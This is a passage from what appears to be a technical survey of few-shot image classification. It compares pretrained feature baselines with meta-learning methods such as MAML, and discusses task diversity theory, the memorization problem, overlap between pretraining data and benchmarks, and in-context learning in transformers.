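| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.64% | 78.63% | 65.99% | 81.56% |
| Pretraining baseline | ResNet-12 | 62.02% | 79.64% | 69.74% | 84.41% |
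| Pretraining baseline with self-distillation | ResNet-12 | 64.82% | 82.14% | 71.52% | 86.03% |

The baseline and MetaOptNet were about even on miniImageNet, and the baseline led by about three to four points on tieredImageNet. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, the baseline was a point behind MetaOptNet on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks and ahead by 1.5 to 3.6 points on the rest.

Many of the rival scores in Tian and colleagues' comparison, including those of MAML and prototypical networks, come from much smaller networks. Pretraining therefore doesn't account for the whole 13-point gap between MAML's 48.70% and the baseline's 62.02%, because the baseline lost almost seven points when it ran on a four-layer network. Tian and colleagues conclude that their four-layer version also outperforms other methods with the same network. This is nearly true, but one earlier method in their table, GCR, scored slightly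 higher on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, with 72.34% to the baseline's 71.56%.

The baseline's accuracy also depends on choices made after pretraining. With logistic regression on the raw features, the ResNet-12 baseline scored 58.74% on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, about four points below MetaOptNet. Scaling every feature vector to the same length raised this to 61.56%, and fitting the classifier on five altered copies of each support image added the last half point. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the same network scored only 56.29% on 1-shot and 69.96% on 5-shot tasks.

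Pretraining varies between papers as much as the classifier head does. Goldblum and colleagues got 56.2% from an ordinary ResNet-12 with a support vector machine, nearly six points below Tian and colleagues' baseline. That gap is larger than the gaps between most of the methods in dispute, so a comparison with "the pretraining baseline" is of little use unless the reader knows how well that baseline was trained.

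Fine-tuning slightly helped Dhillon and colleagues' pretrained WRN-28-10, raising its score on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks from 56.2% to 57.7%. Tian and colleagues inferred that fine-tuning on so few images does harm, because their own network of the same design scored 61.1% when kept fixed after pretraining. Since fine-tuning had raised Dhillon and colleagues' score, the difference between the two papers' results must have come from the pretraining or the head.

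**Self-distillation** gave the baseline another two to three points on miniImageNet and slightly less on tieredImageNet. Once the first network has finished training, a second network of the same design starts from scratch on the same images. It learns from the true labels and also from the probabilities that the first network assigns to every class. Write φ₁ for the first body and φ₂ for the second. The second minimises

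½ · (cross-entropy with the true labels) + ½ · KL(predictions of φ₂, predictions of φ₁)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A label only identifies a photograph as a goat, while the first network's probabilities also show that a goat looks more like a horse than like an airplane. Researchers can repeat the procedure with a third network and a fourth, but accuracy starts to fall after the first few rounds. None of this involves few-shot tasks.

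**Self-supervised features** did about as well as supervised ones. Tian and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on miniImageNet's training images without any labels. One self-supervised method, CMC, scored 56.1% on 1-shot and 73.9% on 5-shot tasks, and ordinary supervised training of a ResNet-50 scored 57.6% and 73.8%. A model can therefore do nearly as well on this benchmark without knowing what the training classes are, let alone practising on tasks made from them. (All of these scores are below those of the smaller ResNet-12, perhaps because a ResNet-50 is too large for miniImageNet's 38,400 training images.)

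### Pretraining first, then meta-training

Many later methods combine the two by meta-training a pretrained body. Zeng's 2025 paper, which describes work from about five years earlier, lists two such methods, both using a ResNet. FEAT, which uses an attention layer to adjust features to the task, scored 66.8% on 1-shot and 82.1% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks. Zeng's own method scored 66.9% and 82.5%. By comparison, Tian and colleagues' self-distilled baseline scored 64.8% and 82.1%.

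Meta-training thus seems to have added about two points on 1-shot tasks and almost nothing on 5-shot tasks. Ye and Chao's version of MAML, which also started from a pretrained body, did better on 5-shot tasks, with 84.3%. With four-layer networks, FEAT and Zeng's method were within a point of the plain baseline on both kinds of task. These comparisons are between papers with different training settings, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

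### Choosing the training and the adaptation separately

Vinyals and colleagues held that training conditions should match test conditions, which implies that a body trained for one kind of head should work best with that head. Luo, Wu and colleagues tested this in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) by combining many trained bodies with eight ways of adapting to a task. They used 5-way 5-shot tasks from nine datasets, including drawings, fungi and traffic signs, but left out ImageNet because some of the bodies had been trained on its labels.

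They call training and adaptation methods uncorrelated if changing the training method never changes how the adaptation methods rank, and vice versa, apart from differences within the margin of error. The table shows some of their results, all for ResNet-12 backbones trained on miniImageNet.

| Training of the body | Nearest class average | Support vector machine | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
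| Prototypical networks | 63.7% | 61.7% | 74.2% |
| MetaOptNet | 65.8% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 64.9% | 74.9% |
| FEAT | 69.1% | 67.2% | 76.8% |

Prototypical networks are trained to classify images by comparing them with class averages, but their body did three points worse with this method than an ordinarily pretrained one. MetaOptNet's body also had no advantage with a support vector machine, the head it was trained with. At least on these datasets, training with a particular head did not make the body work better with that head. Goldblum and colleagues found an advantage for MetaOptNet on miniImageNet's own test classes, but it may not carry over to other kinds of image.

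Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers can pick the best training method and the best adaptation method separately. This looks sound as a rule of thumb, but their results contain an exception. A prototypical network trained on all of ImageNet trailed FEAT by 1.4 points with a support vector machine and led it by 1.6 points with fine-tuning. Both differences exceed the margins of error, so the ranking of the two depended on the adaptation method.

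They also varied the amount of pretraining data, using subsets of ImageNet. Adding images per class soon stopped helping, but test error kept falling as a power law of the number of classes. Ordinary training and prototypical networks did about equally well on small subsets, but ordinary training pulled ahead as the data grew. miniImageNet has 64 training classes, so it is an unusually favorable benchmark for meta-learning.

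### Outside data and the highest current scores

In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) dropped the rule that a model may train only on the benchmark's own images. They started with vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, already trained on large outside collections. They meta-trained each one as a prototypical network on the benchmark and, when the test images were of a new kind, fine-tuned it for each task.

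Most of the improvement came from pretraining. A small transformer pretrained on ImageNet with DINO, a self-supervised method, scored 88.8% on 1-shot and 97.0% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks before any meta-training. Meta-training raised the scores to 93.1% and 98.0%. The same transformer without outside data reached only 49.1% on 5-shot tasks, because miniImageNet is too small to train it well.

The choice of meta-learning method made little difference with this backbone. MetaOptNet scored 92.2% and 97.8%, slightly below the much simpler prototypical network. On CIFAR-FS, however, meta-training raised 1-shot accuracy from 59.1% to 81.1%. Hu and colleagues did not compare this with ordinary training on the same images, so the gain may come simply from training on tiny, blurry photographs.

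The next table shows how the highest scores now compare. The first two rows are for methods that train on the benchmark's own images.

| Method | Outside data | miniImageNet 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-shot | tieredImageNet 1-shot | tieredImageNet 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distilled baseline (2020) | None | 64.82% | 82.14% | 71.52% | 86.03% |
| DAFIC (2026) | Only through a depth estimator | 77.71% | 90.35% | 80.10% | 91.05% |
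| Larger transformer, DINO, then meta-training (2022) | ImageNet without labels | 95.3% | 98.4% | – | – |
| Small transformer, supervised, then meta-training (2022) | ImageNet with labels | – | 99.4% | – | – |

*Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (Miao, Talavera and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called DAFIC. A separate model estimates how far away each part of a photograph is. A small transformer trains on the images together with these depth maps, and the method compares query and support images patch by patch. The depth estimator brings in some outside knowledge, so DAFIC's scores aren't perfectly comparable with those of older methods. Progress under the original rules has been slow in any case. *MPA* (2026) lists a 2022 method at 74.6% on 1-shot miniImageNet, three points below DAFIC.

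The "adaptation" step in DAFIC reweights the patches of each image using that image's own depth map and summary features. The method does not use the support set until it compares images, so despite its name, it does not adapt its features to the task. The highest recent scores without large-scale image pretraining therefore also come from feature reuse.

Hu and colleagues did not test on tieredImageNet. The nearest recent figure comes from *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), in which CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, scored 94.3% on 5-way 5-shot tasks drawn from ImageNet. Those tasks are not restricted to tieredImageNet's test classes, so the score isn't directly comparable to tieredImageNet results.

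Researchers still use the old protocol alongside the new one. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) tests on both benchmarks with ResNet-12 and avoids CLIP-based tests because CLIP learns about the classes partly from language.

### Test classes the network has already seen

All the classes in miniImageNet and tieredImageNet come from ImageNet. A 1-shot miniImageNet task may require a model to recognise lions from a single photograph. A network pretrained on ImageNet with labels has already trained on about a thousand photographs labelled as lions, possibly including those in the test, so it needs the support image only to learn that lions are, say, class 2 in this task.

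The problem is just as bad for tieredImageNet. Pretraining on ImageNet undoes its split by category, since the network sees every category in advance. Even training on one of the two benchmarks and testing on the other can have this problem. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) points out that some studies treat them as separate datasets although both come from ImageNet.

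*Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its network's pretraining data may include miniImageNet's held-out classes. *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Video Classification* (2021) describes the same problem in video benchmarks, where pretrained networks may have to generalise only to new examples of classes already in their pretraining data.

Hu and colleagues' first defence is that DINO uses no labels, so it can't have learned which images are lions. Labels do help somewhat. Before any meta-training, the small transformer scored 98.8% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks when pretrained with ImageNet labels and 97.0% without them. But a self-supervised network has still been trained on images from the test classes, and it can learn to group photographs of lions together without labels.

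Their second defence is that CLIP, trained on a different collection of images, did about as well as DINO (98.1% against 98.4%) with a transformer of the same size. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) argues similarly, citing a check in which CLIP's creators found no significant overlap between ImageNet and the 400 million captioned images used to train the original model. This makes it unlikely that high scores depend on having seen the exact test photographs. But such collections surely include many captioned images of the test classes, such as lions and school buses, so the classes aren't new to the models.

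Hu and colleagues accept that the overlap matters when testing a meta-learning algorithm. They argue that it matters much less in practice, where the goal is a good classifier from a few labels and any prior knowledge is welcome. That is reasonable, but allowing any prior knowledge changes what the benchmark measures. A score of 95% then shows how well a model can pick out classes it already knows, and gives little evidence of how well it learns new ones.

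One can also remove the overlap between the pretraining data and the benchmark. *Few-Shot Few-Shot Learning and the role of Spatial Attention* (2020) pretrained a network on Places, a collection of scenes, and looked for miniImageNet classes that the network consistently labelled as one kind of scene. After checking these by hand, it dropped six classes, including two test classes, "school bus" and "bookshop". Many photographs of indoor bus stations contain a bus, so the network could have learned about buses from them.

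Much of the improvement would probably remain without the leak, though exactly how much is uncertain. Dhillon and colleagues pretrained a network on 7,491 classes from ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and tested it on 13,007 other classes. Without fine-tuning, it scored 87.2% on 5-way 1-shot tasks, compared with 67.5% for the same design on tieredImageNet. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the test classes differ and some may be closely related to training classes. Still, it suggests that pretraining on many more classes helps a great deal even when the test classes are not among them.

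### What is left for meta-learning to explain

If logistic regression on top of a fixed network body reaches 82% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, a method's score of 80% is no evidence that it has learned how to learn. A higher score could come from better features or from a learned ability to adapt, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between them on these benchmarks.

Low task diversity is one explanation for why fixed features do so well. It allows tasks to be merged, and Tian and colleagues partly attribute the features' success to this merging. When they instead trained a shared body with a separate head for each task, 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 62.0% to 58.5%. However, their self-supervised training produced good features without labels, which suggests that merging the labels is not essential.

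Luo and colleagues attribute this to the test tasks instead. A miniImageNet task has only 5 or 25 support images, which is very few for fine-tuning a whole network. The test images also resemble the training images. On a measure of how much the useful features shift between training and testing, miniImageNet scores 0.056, while the other datasets in their comparison, apart from ImageNet itself, score between 0.080 and 0.205. In their experiments, fine-tuning had no clear advantage on ImageNet tasks with one or five examples per class, but it did better when tasks had more classes, more examples or a different kind of image.

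On this account, even a model very good at adapting its body would gain little on miniImageNet, however varied its training. Both explanations may be true, and we can't distinguish them using the scores of pretrained networks. That would take an experiment that varies the training tasks while keeping the test tasks and the network the same.

These results do not show that meta-learning is pointless. Tian and colleagues explicitly reject that reading and expect methods like MAML to remain useful elsewhere, for example in reinforcement learning. Later work also reports that MAML matches pretraining when both use a network of the same size. And one good feature extractor may not be enough for every task. When Luo and colleagues pretrained on more and more of ImageNet, accuracy kept improving on most datasets, but on Omniglot and photographs of skin lesions it rose and then fell.

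## Why might training tasks need to differ from one another?

A model can learn to change its features for each task only if doing so lowers the training loss, and it doesn't if one fixed set of features already solves every training task. Miranda and colleagues therefore suspect that the main problem in few-shot research is the design of the benchmarks rather than the algorithms.

More varied tasks would not necessarily produce feature adaptation. A single feature extractor can handle very varied tasks without adapting if it has enough features. In one well-developed theory, variety matters instead because it lets a model learn good features and then reuse them unchanged.

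### What the training loss rewards

MAML's outer loop minimizes only the loss after adaptation. If a single body allows a near-perfect solution to every training task once the head has adapted, training can bring the loss close to zero without finding a useful way to change the body. The loss doesn't penalize changes to the body, but it gives them no advantage.

For miniImageNet, a perfect version of Tian and colleagues' 64-way classifier would solve every training task. It would have one feature for each training class, so the head would only have to connect the task's five classes to the right outputs.

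Real networks only approximate this body, so adaptation could still help a little during training, probably more in a small network. Adaptation might also help at test time, since this body has no feature for electric guitars. But the training loss includes only training tasks, so it can't reward a skill needed only for new classes.

### When a model ignores the support set

A model can also fail to adapt because it doesn't use the support set at all. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker et al., 2019) calls this the memorization problem. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts from a picture how far an object has been rotated from its standard position. The standard position is arbitrary, so for a new object the model can only learn it from the support set. But the model can memorize the standard position of every training object, then recognize the object in the query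 image and give the right answer without the support set.

Write D for the support set, x\* for a query input, ŷ\* for the model's prediction and θ for everything the model learned in meta-training. Memorization is complete when

I(ŷ\*; D | x\*, θ) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the prediction depends on the query input and the trained parameters, and changing the support set would make no difference. This does harm only if the correct answer does depend on the support set, as it does for a new object.

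Yin and colleagues trained MAML on 50 objects and tested it on 15 others, where its mean squared error was 5.39. The error fell to 2.26 when they penalized the information stored in the parameters that the inner loop doesn't adapt. Each training run produced a model that either memorized or adapted, and the memorizing models had lower training error, so training for longer or with a better optimiser would not have solved the problem.

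Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive if no single model can solve them all at once. Unlike the rotation tasks, miniImageNet's tasks are mutually exclusive, but only because the benchmark renumbers the classes for every task. When Yin and colleagues gave each class one permanent number, MAML's accuracy on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks was 26.3%, compared with 41.1% for a nearest-neighbour classifier and 43.6% for MAML with the penalty. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, MAML scored 7.8% without the penalty and 83.3% with it.

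When the classes are renumbered for each task, a model that ignores the support set can't do well even in training. Miranda and colleagues trained MAML on miniImageNet with no inner steps, and its accuracy stayed close to chance.

The memorization problem may also affect much larger models. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) treats each user of a frozen language model as a task and the user's profile as the support set. It describes its negative result as a clear case of this problem.

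### How much renumbering the classes achieves

Renumbering the classes in each task forces a model to use the support set, but the model's body doesn't need to change, because only the head needs to depend on the numbering. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, compare the numbering to an encryption key that the model must recover from the support set. Five classes can be numbered in 120 ways, so the key contains log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits of information, all of which the head can store.

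Rajendran and colleagues also separated the effect of renumbering the classes from the effect of mixing them. They first divided miniImageNet's training classes into fixed groups of five, which allows at most 12 tasks, and kept the numbering fixed. They then shuffled the numbers within each group. Finally, they used the standard procedure, which draws a new group for each task. The table shows accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks.

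| Training tasks | MAML | Prototypical networks | Matching networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, fixed numbers | 30.2% | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Fixed groups, shuffled numbers | 42.7% | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| New groups and numbers each time | 46.0% | 37.2% | 39.8% |

(The scores for prototypical and matching networks come from another project's implementations and are well below the usual ones.)

Most of MAML's improvement came from shuffling the class numbers. Shuffling made no difference to the other two methods, which compare images with one another and so don't depend on the numbering. But mixing the classes helped all three methods, including prototypical networks, whose feature extractor stays fixed during a task. Rajendran and colleagues attribute this to the model having to distinguish each class from a wider range of others. This suggests that more varied tasks can produce better fixed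 features, which is a separate benefit from teaching a model to adapt its features.

### A linear example

A small linear model shows how variety can help in these two ways. Suppose that each task asks for a number y, computed from an input x as

y = wₜ · (Bx)

The body B turns the input x into a few features, and each task t has its own head wₜ, which gives each feature a weight. Let x consist of three independent numbers with mean zero and equal variance, and let the true body keep the first two, so that Bx = (x₁, x₂). The third number is irrelevant to every task.

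If the heads are all multiples of one vector, the model can learn only one feature. With heads (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−3, −3), the answer to every training task is a multiple of x₁ + x₂, so a body with the features x₁ + x₂ and x₃ solves them all perfectly. But if a new task has the head (1, −1), this body is useless, because the answer is x₁ − x₂, which is uncorrelated with both features. More examples of the same training tasks would not help, because this body and the right one both fit them perfectly.

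**If the heads vary,** the model can learn the whole body. Training tasks with heads (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the targets x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A two-feature body can solve both only if it carries the same information as the true one. The model then needs to learn only two weights for a new task. With three input numbers, this reduces the number of noise-free examples needed only from three to two, but with 100 it would reduce the number from 100 to two.

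In this second case, the network's body had to be learned from varied tasks, but it then stays the same for every task, so the model only reuses features.

If the body varies from task to task, so that y = wₜ · (Bₜx), a narrow fixed body may no longer be enough. Suppose x is 100 numbers arranged in 50 pairs, and each task uses one pair with its own two weights. No two-feature body works for every task, and although a body that passes on all 100 numbers would, an ordinary linear head then needs 100 examples to fit its weights.

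A learner that knew the pattern would usually need only three examples. Two examples determine the weights for each candidate pair of features, and the third rules out the wrong pairs. Meta-learning could in principle reduce the number of examples needed in this way, if the model learned from training how tasks differ as well as what they share. But the differences must follow a pattern. If the relevant features changed arbitrarily from task to task, no method could find them from a few examples.

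Even here, the body doesn't have to change. It could keep all 100 features, and the head could be trained to select the right pair. Whether this counts as feature adaptation depends on how one separates the body from the head.

### The theory of learning shared features

The case with varied heads has a substantial theory behind it. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, study the same linear model with noise. Let there be T training tasks with n₁ examples each, and a new task with n₂ examples. If the input has d numbers and the body k features, the expected error on the new task is of the order of

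dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂

compared with d/n₂ for a model that learns the new task from scratch. The first term is the cost of learning the body from all the training examples together, and the second is the cost of fitting a new head. With d = 100, k = 2, T = 1,000 and 200 examples in every task, the total is 0.011, compared with 0.5 from scratch (leaving out constants and the noise level).

This result requires the heads of the training tasks to cover all k directions about evenly, a form of diversity that makes it possible to pool examples across tasks. Without such a condition, earlier theory could guarantee only an error that shrinks as the number of tasks grows, no matter how many examples each task has.

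Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the idea to non-linear bodies and give a general definition of task diversity. Take any candidate body h′ and compare it with the true body h, refitting the head for each task. Let d̄(h′; h) be the average extra loss on the training tasks, and d(h′; h) the largest extra loss on any new task of interest. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every candidate,

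d(h′; h) ≤ d̄(h′; h)/ν + ε

If tasks are diverse in this sense, a body that does well in training can't do very badly on a new task.

In the linear case, ν depends on how spread out the heads are, measured by the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wₜwₜᵀ. For the heads (1, 1) and (1, −1), this eigenvalue is 1. For (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which point in nearly the same direction, it is 0.01, and the part of the error bound that comes from learning the body becomes 100 times larger. If all the heads point the same way, the eigenvalue is 0 and the guarantee disappears. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) also concludes, for a more general kind of model, that training can't recover a shared direction that no training task uses.

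*MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* explains how MAML and ANIL use this variety. The inner loop fits the head to each task before the outer loop updates the body. If the tasks are diverse, the adapted heads point in different directions, and together they improve the body in all k directions. Without an inner loop, all tasks share one head, and each update can improve the body in at most one direction. In the experiments, the shared head pointed in roughly the same direction throughout training, so the model never learned the right body.

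All tasks in this setting share one correct body, so changing the body in the inner loop can hinder learning. The proof for MAML assumes a better initialization than the proof for ANIL does, and how good it must be depends on how diverse the tasks are.

miniImageNet may well be diverse enough by this definition. Tasks drawn at random use each of the 64 training classes about equally often, so the heads should cover the features that separate those classes. Its tasks could therefore be varied enough to teach good features while giving the model no reason to change them. Calling the benchmark "low in diversity" without saying which kind is misleading.

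### Can a fixed body be wide enough?

*How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) proves that feature adaptation can be necessary when tasks share a body only approximately. In the paper's hardest linear case, each task combines a shared part, which uses k features, with a deviation of its own. One method learns a single k-feature body and keeps it frozen across the training tasks. The other learns a body that can be adapted to each task with a small change.

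The frozen method learns the wrong features, even with unlimited training tasks and data. The deviations account for twice as much of the output variance as the shared part, so a body with only k features uses all of them to represent the deviations. In the worst case, its error on a new task is of the order of σ²d/n, where σ is the noise level and n the number of examples, which is no better than learning the task from scratch. The method that allows small changes has an error of the order of σ/√n, which is much lower when there are about as many examples as input dimensions. A simulation with k = 2 and 1,000 training tasks agreed with the theory.

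However, the deviations in this construction also lie in only k directions. A frozen body with 2k features could represent both the shared part and the deviations, and an ordinary linear head could then solve every task. The proof therefore shows only that adaptation can beat a fixed body that is too narrow. This limitation is important for image networks, which may have 640 features or more.

*First-order ANIL provably learns representations despite overparametrization* (Yüksel, Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) studies linear bodies with more features than the tasks need. In the limit of infinitely many training tasks, the body still learned essentially the shared directions and left the extra capacity unused. A wide body thus has the features for a varied set of tasks only if the training tasks required them. This is a reason to vary the training tasks even if one expects fixed features to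 outperform adaptation.

### Random networks as training tasks

Miranda and colleagues wanted to know whether MAML would change its features if the tasks were different. In each of their regression tasks, the model had to imitate a four-layer neural network with random weights, using inputs between −1 and 1. They drew the weights of the first three layers from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ₁, and those of the last layer from one with standard deviation 1. Raising σ₁ makes the networks' early layers differ more from task to task, which was meant to ensure that changing only MAML's head would no longer be enough.

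Miranda and colleagues trained a network of the same design with MAML and measured how much the inner loop changed its first three layers, using 1 minus the CCA similarity, where 0 means no change. Raghu and colleagues' miniImageNet result corresponds to 0.10 ± 0.02 on this scale, so Miranda and colleagues took the top of that range, 0.12, as the value to exceed. They used a single small inner step to make a large change less likely.

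The change in MAML's features exceeded 0.12 in each of more than 16 versions of the benchmark. In one version with 200 training functions, it was 0.36 ± 0.12. MAML can therefore change its features considerably, so the algorithm alone does not explain why it fails to do so on miniImageNet.

Miranda and colleagues say that they got this result by changing only the benchmark. They did keep the algorithm the same, but they also replaced a convolutional network with a fully connected one, and classification with regression. Either change could affect how much the features move. The figure of 0.36 also comes from a version with σ₁ = 1, where each weight in the early layers varies exactly as much as each weight in the last layer, so the early layers were not made especially variable.

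A result in the paper's appendix fits less well with the claim that such tasks require adaptation. MAML with no inner steps reached zero training loss on a synthetic regression task, although it did poorly on new functions. If this was one of the random-network benchmarks, a single unadapted network had solved all its training tasks, so they were not mutually exclusive. The feature changes under ordinary MAML would then not have been needed to solve those tasks.

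Raising the number of inner steps at test time from 1 to 32 had little effect on either the features or the validation error. Ye and Chao found gains from longer inner loops on image benchmarks, but they also used those longer loops in training. Miranda and colleagues did not freeze the network's body or train ANIL on their tasks, so it is unclear how much of the model's accuracy depended on the changes they measured.

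### Large changes where two features would do

The largest change that Miranda and colleagues report with a margin of error, 0.44 ± 0.11, came from a different set of tasks, the sine waves that Finn and colleagues used to introduce MAML. Each task has its own amplitude A and phase φ, and a program can generate any number of tasks.

Sine waves with different phases look as though they need different features, but two fixed ones are enough:

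A sin(x − φ) = (A cos φ) sin x − (A sin φ) cos x

A body that computes sin x and cos x can solve every task in this family with a new two-weight head, so, as in the linear example with varied heads, the features don't need to change. MAML still changed them more here than on the random networks with 200 functions, though the margins of error overlap.

Other methods confirm that these tasks can be solved in more than one way. *Information Theoretic Meta Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2020) keeps a trained network's features fixed and fits what is effectively a linear head. With four examples, its predictions closely matched a new sine wave. *Modular Meta-Learning with Shrinkage* (2019) found that adapting only the first layer gave nearly the same predictions as its full method, which learns how much each layer should change.

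As with BOIL, a large change in features shows what an algorithm does on a benchmark, but not what the benchmark requires.

The sine-wave tasks show that meta-learning can be useful even when features don't need to adapt. Finn and colleagues also trained a single network on all the sine waves at once and then fine-tuned it on each new one, but it failed to adapt with so few examples. The training tasks require different outputs for the same input, so they can't be merged into one consistent problem as miniImageNet's tasks can.

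### Too few tasks, or tasks too alike?

When Miranda and colleagues trained MAML on 200 random functions, the validation error eventually rose while the training error kept falling. They saw this overfitting in more than 30 experiments. With an unlimited supply of sine waves, the two errors fell together and were indistinguishable. They conclude that MAML overfits when the number of tasks or classes is limited, and that it would suit lifelong learning better than benchmarks with a fixed set of classes.

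The comparison can't establish this by itself, because the limited tasks were random networks and the unlimited ones were sine waves, which have two adjustable numbers and may be easier to generalise across. A fairer test would vary the number of tasks within one family. *Is Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta Learning Better than Model-Agnostic Meta Learning, Provably?* (2022) did this with sine waves that also differed in frequency. With 100 training tasks, MAML's error on new tasks fell at first and then rose. With more tasks, the error was lower. So the number of tasks seems to matter, as Miranda and colleagues suspected.

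A benchmark can have many tasks without much diversity. Two features are enough to fit an unlimited supply of sine waves, while 200 random networks may need many more. Miranda and colleagues found overfitting on miniImageNet despite its millions of possible tasks. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 20 points with a ResNet-12 and 30 points with a ResNet-18. Adding classes might close some of that gap without making it useful to adapt the model's body.

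### Varied training tasks or a shift at test time

Miranda and colleagues ask for training tasks that differ more from *one another*, whereas people who want harder benchmarks often ask for test tasks that differ more from the training tasks. If a model is trained on everyday photographs and tested on X-rays, the shift between training and test is large, but one fixed feature extractor may still be enough to solve all the training tasks. In that case, nothing in training would have required the model to learn to adapt its features, which it may need to do at test time.

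These two requirements are also separate conditions in Du and colleagues' theory. One is that the heads of the training tasks cover all the shared features. Another is that the training inputs vary in every direction that the new task's inputs do. Training on many kinds of problem about photographs could satisfy the first condition and still leave the model unprepared for X-rays.

Miranda and colleagues apply the distinction to two benchmarks from 2019. The first, by Guo and colleagues, changes the tasks considerably between training and testing. The second, Meta-Dataset, by Triantafillou and colleagues, merges several image datasets. Miranda and colleagues praise the first benchmark's way of testing, but they conjecture that neither benchmark has enough variety in its training tasks to produce large changes in features. They suggest combining a shift at test time with more varied training.

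They did not test this on images, and call the lack of a thorough study on real photographs the most obvious gap in their work. They suggest starting with a benchmark in which two tasks rarely share a class, or in which different tasks need different features. They also want a way to measure the distance between two tasks. The diversity coefficient, which is the average distance between pairs of tasks in a benchmark, later provided one.

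Variety may help mainly by making the training tasks more likely to resemble the test tasks. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared giving every training task the same chance of being chosen with giving more weight to unusual tasks, so that similar ones didn't dominate. Performance depended more on how closely the chosen tasks matched the test tasks than on how varied they were. If this also holds for images, emphasising variety would help when it adds tasks like those in the test, and could do harm when it leaves fewer of them.

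## Do controlled experiments show that varied training tasks produce adaptation?

In controlled experiments, a model trained on few tasks tends to identify which of those tasks it has been given, while a model trained on many can learn a new task from examples. The evidence that it must change its features to do so is much weaker. In the best-known experiment, the model learns to perform ridge regression on fixed inputs, which amounts to fitting a new head.

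These experiments use in-context learning. The model receives a few solved examples and a new question in a single input, and uses the examples to answer without changing its weights. This is a form of meta-learning. The examples are the support set, the question is the query, and training on many such inputs is meta-training.

Most of the models are transformers, whose attention layers let each item in a sequence use information from earlier items. Unlike MAML, a transformer has no built-in procedure for learning a task, so it has to learn one during training. Researchers can identify that procedure by comparing the model's predictions with those of known methods.

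### From recognising old tasks to solving new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task has a hidden vector w of eight numbers, and each answer y is w · x plus noise. The model receives up to 16 pairs of x and y and predicts each y from the pairs before it. The team drew M vectors at random from a normal distribution and trained the model only on those M tasks, with fresh inputs and noise each time. They then tested it on new vectors from the same distribution.

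The team compared the transformer with two reference predictors. The memorising predictor knows the M training tasks and assumes that every sequence comes from one of them. It estimates w as a weighted average of the known vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression ignores the list of training tasks and computes

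ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

from the example inputs X and answers y. It is the best possible predictor when any vector from the normal distribution may turn up.

Suppose x is a single number and the training tasks have slopes 1 and 3. If a new task has slope 5, the memorising predictor can never estimate more than 3, while ridge regression approaches 5 as it gets more examples.

With up to about 64 tasks, training led the transformer to the memorising predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss. With more tasks, the transformer moved away from that predictor and did much better than it on new tasks, though its training loss was higher. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences while keeping the number of tasks fixed. The extra training moved the model away from ridge regression with up to 16,384 tasks (2¹⁴) and closer to it with 32,768 (2¹⁵) or more, so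 they put the threshold between these two numbers. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the whole task space densely grows exponentially with that length, so the model was not just finding a close match among its training tasks. The model also outperformed a version of the memorising predictor that blurred each training task by the optimal amount.

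However, ridge regression works on the raw inputs. As in the linear example with varied heads, all the tasks share one set of features and differ only in how they weight them. The few-shot method R2-D2 applies the same regression on top of a fixed body. So training on many tasks led the transformer to a feature-reuse procedure that few-shot researchers had already written by hand.

### Scrambled images

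In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used image tasks that differed in more than the head. They started with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each task, they shuffled the ten labels and multiplied every image's pixels by one random matrix, which scrambles the picture. A feature that detects a loop or a stroke in one task is therefore useless in the next.

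As the number of tasks grew, the model's behaviour went through three phases:

- **Memorising:** it did well on training tasks from the start, and examples made no difference.
- **Identifying:** examples helped, but only on tasks it had trained on.
- **Learning:** examples also helped on new tasks, which took at least 8,192 training tasks.

In the last phase, a model trained only on scrambled digits did as well on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, as a model trained on Fashion-MNIST itself.

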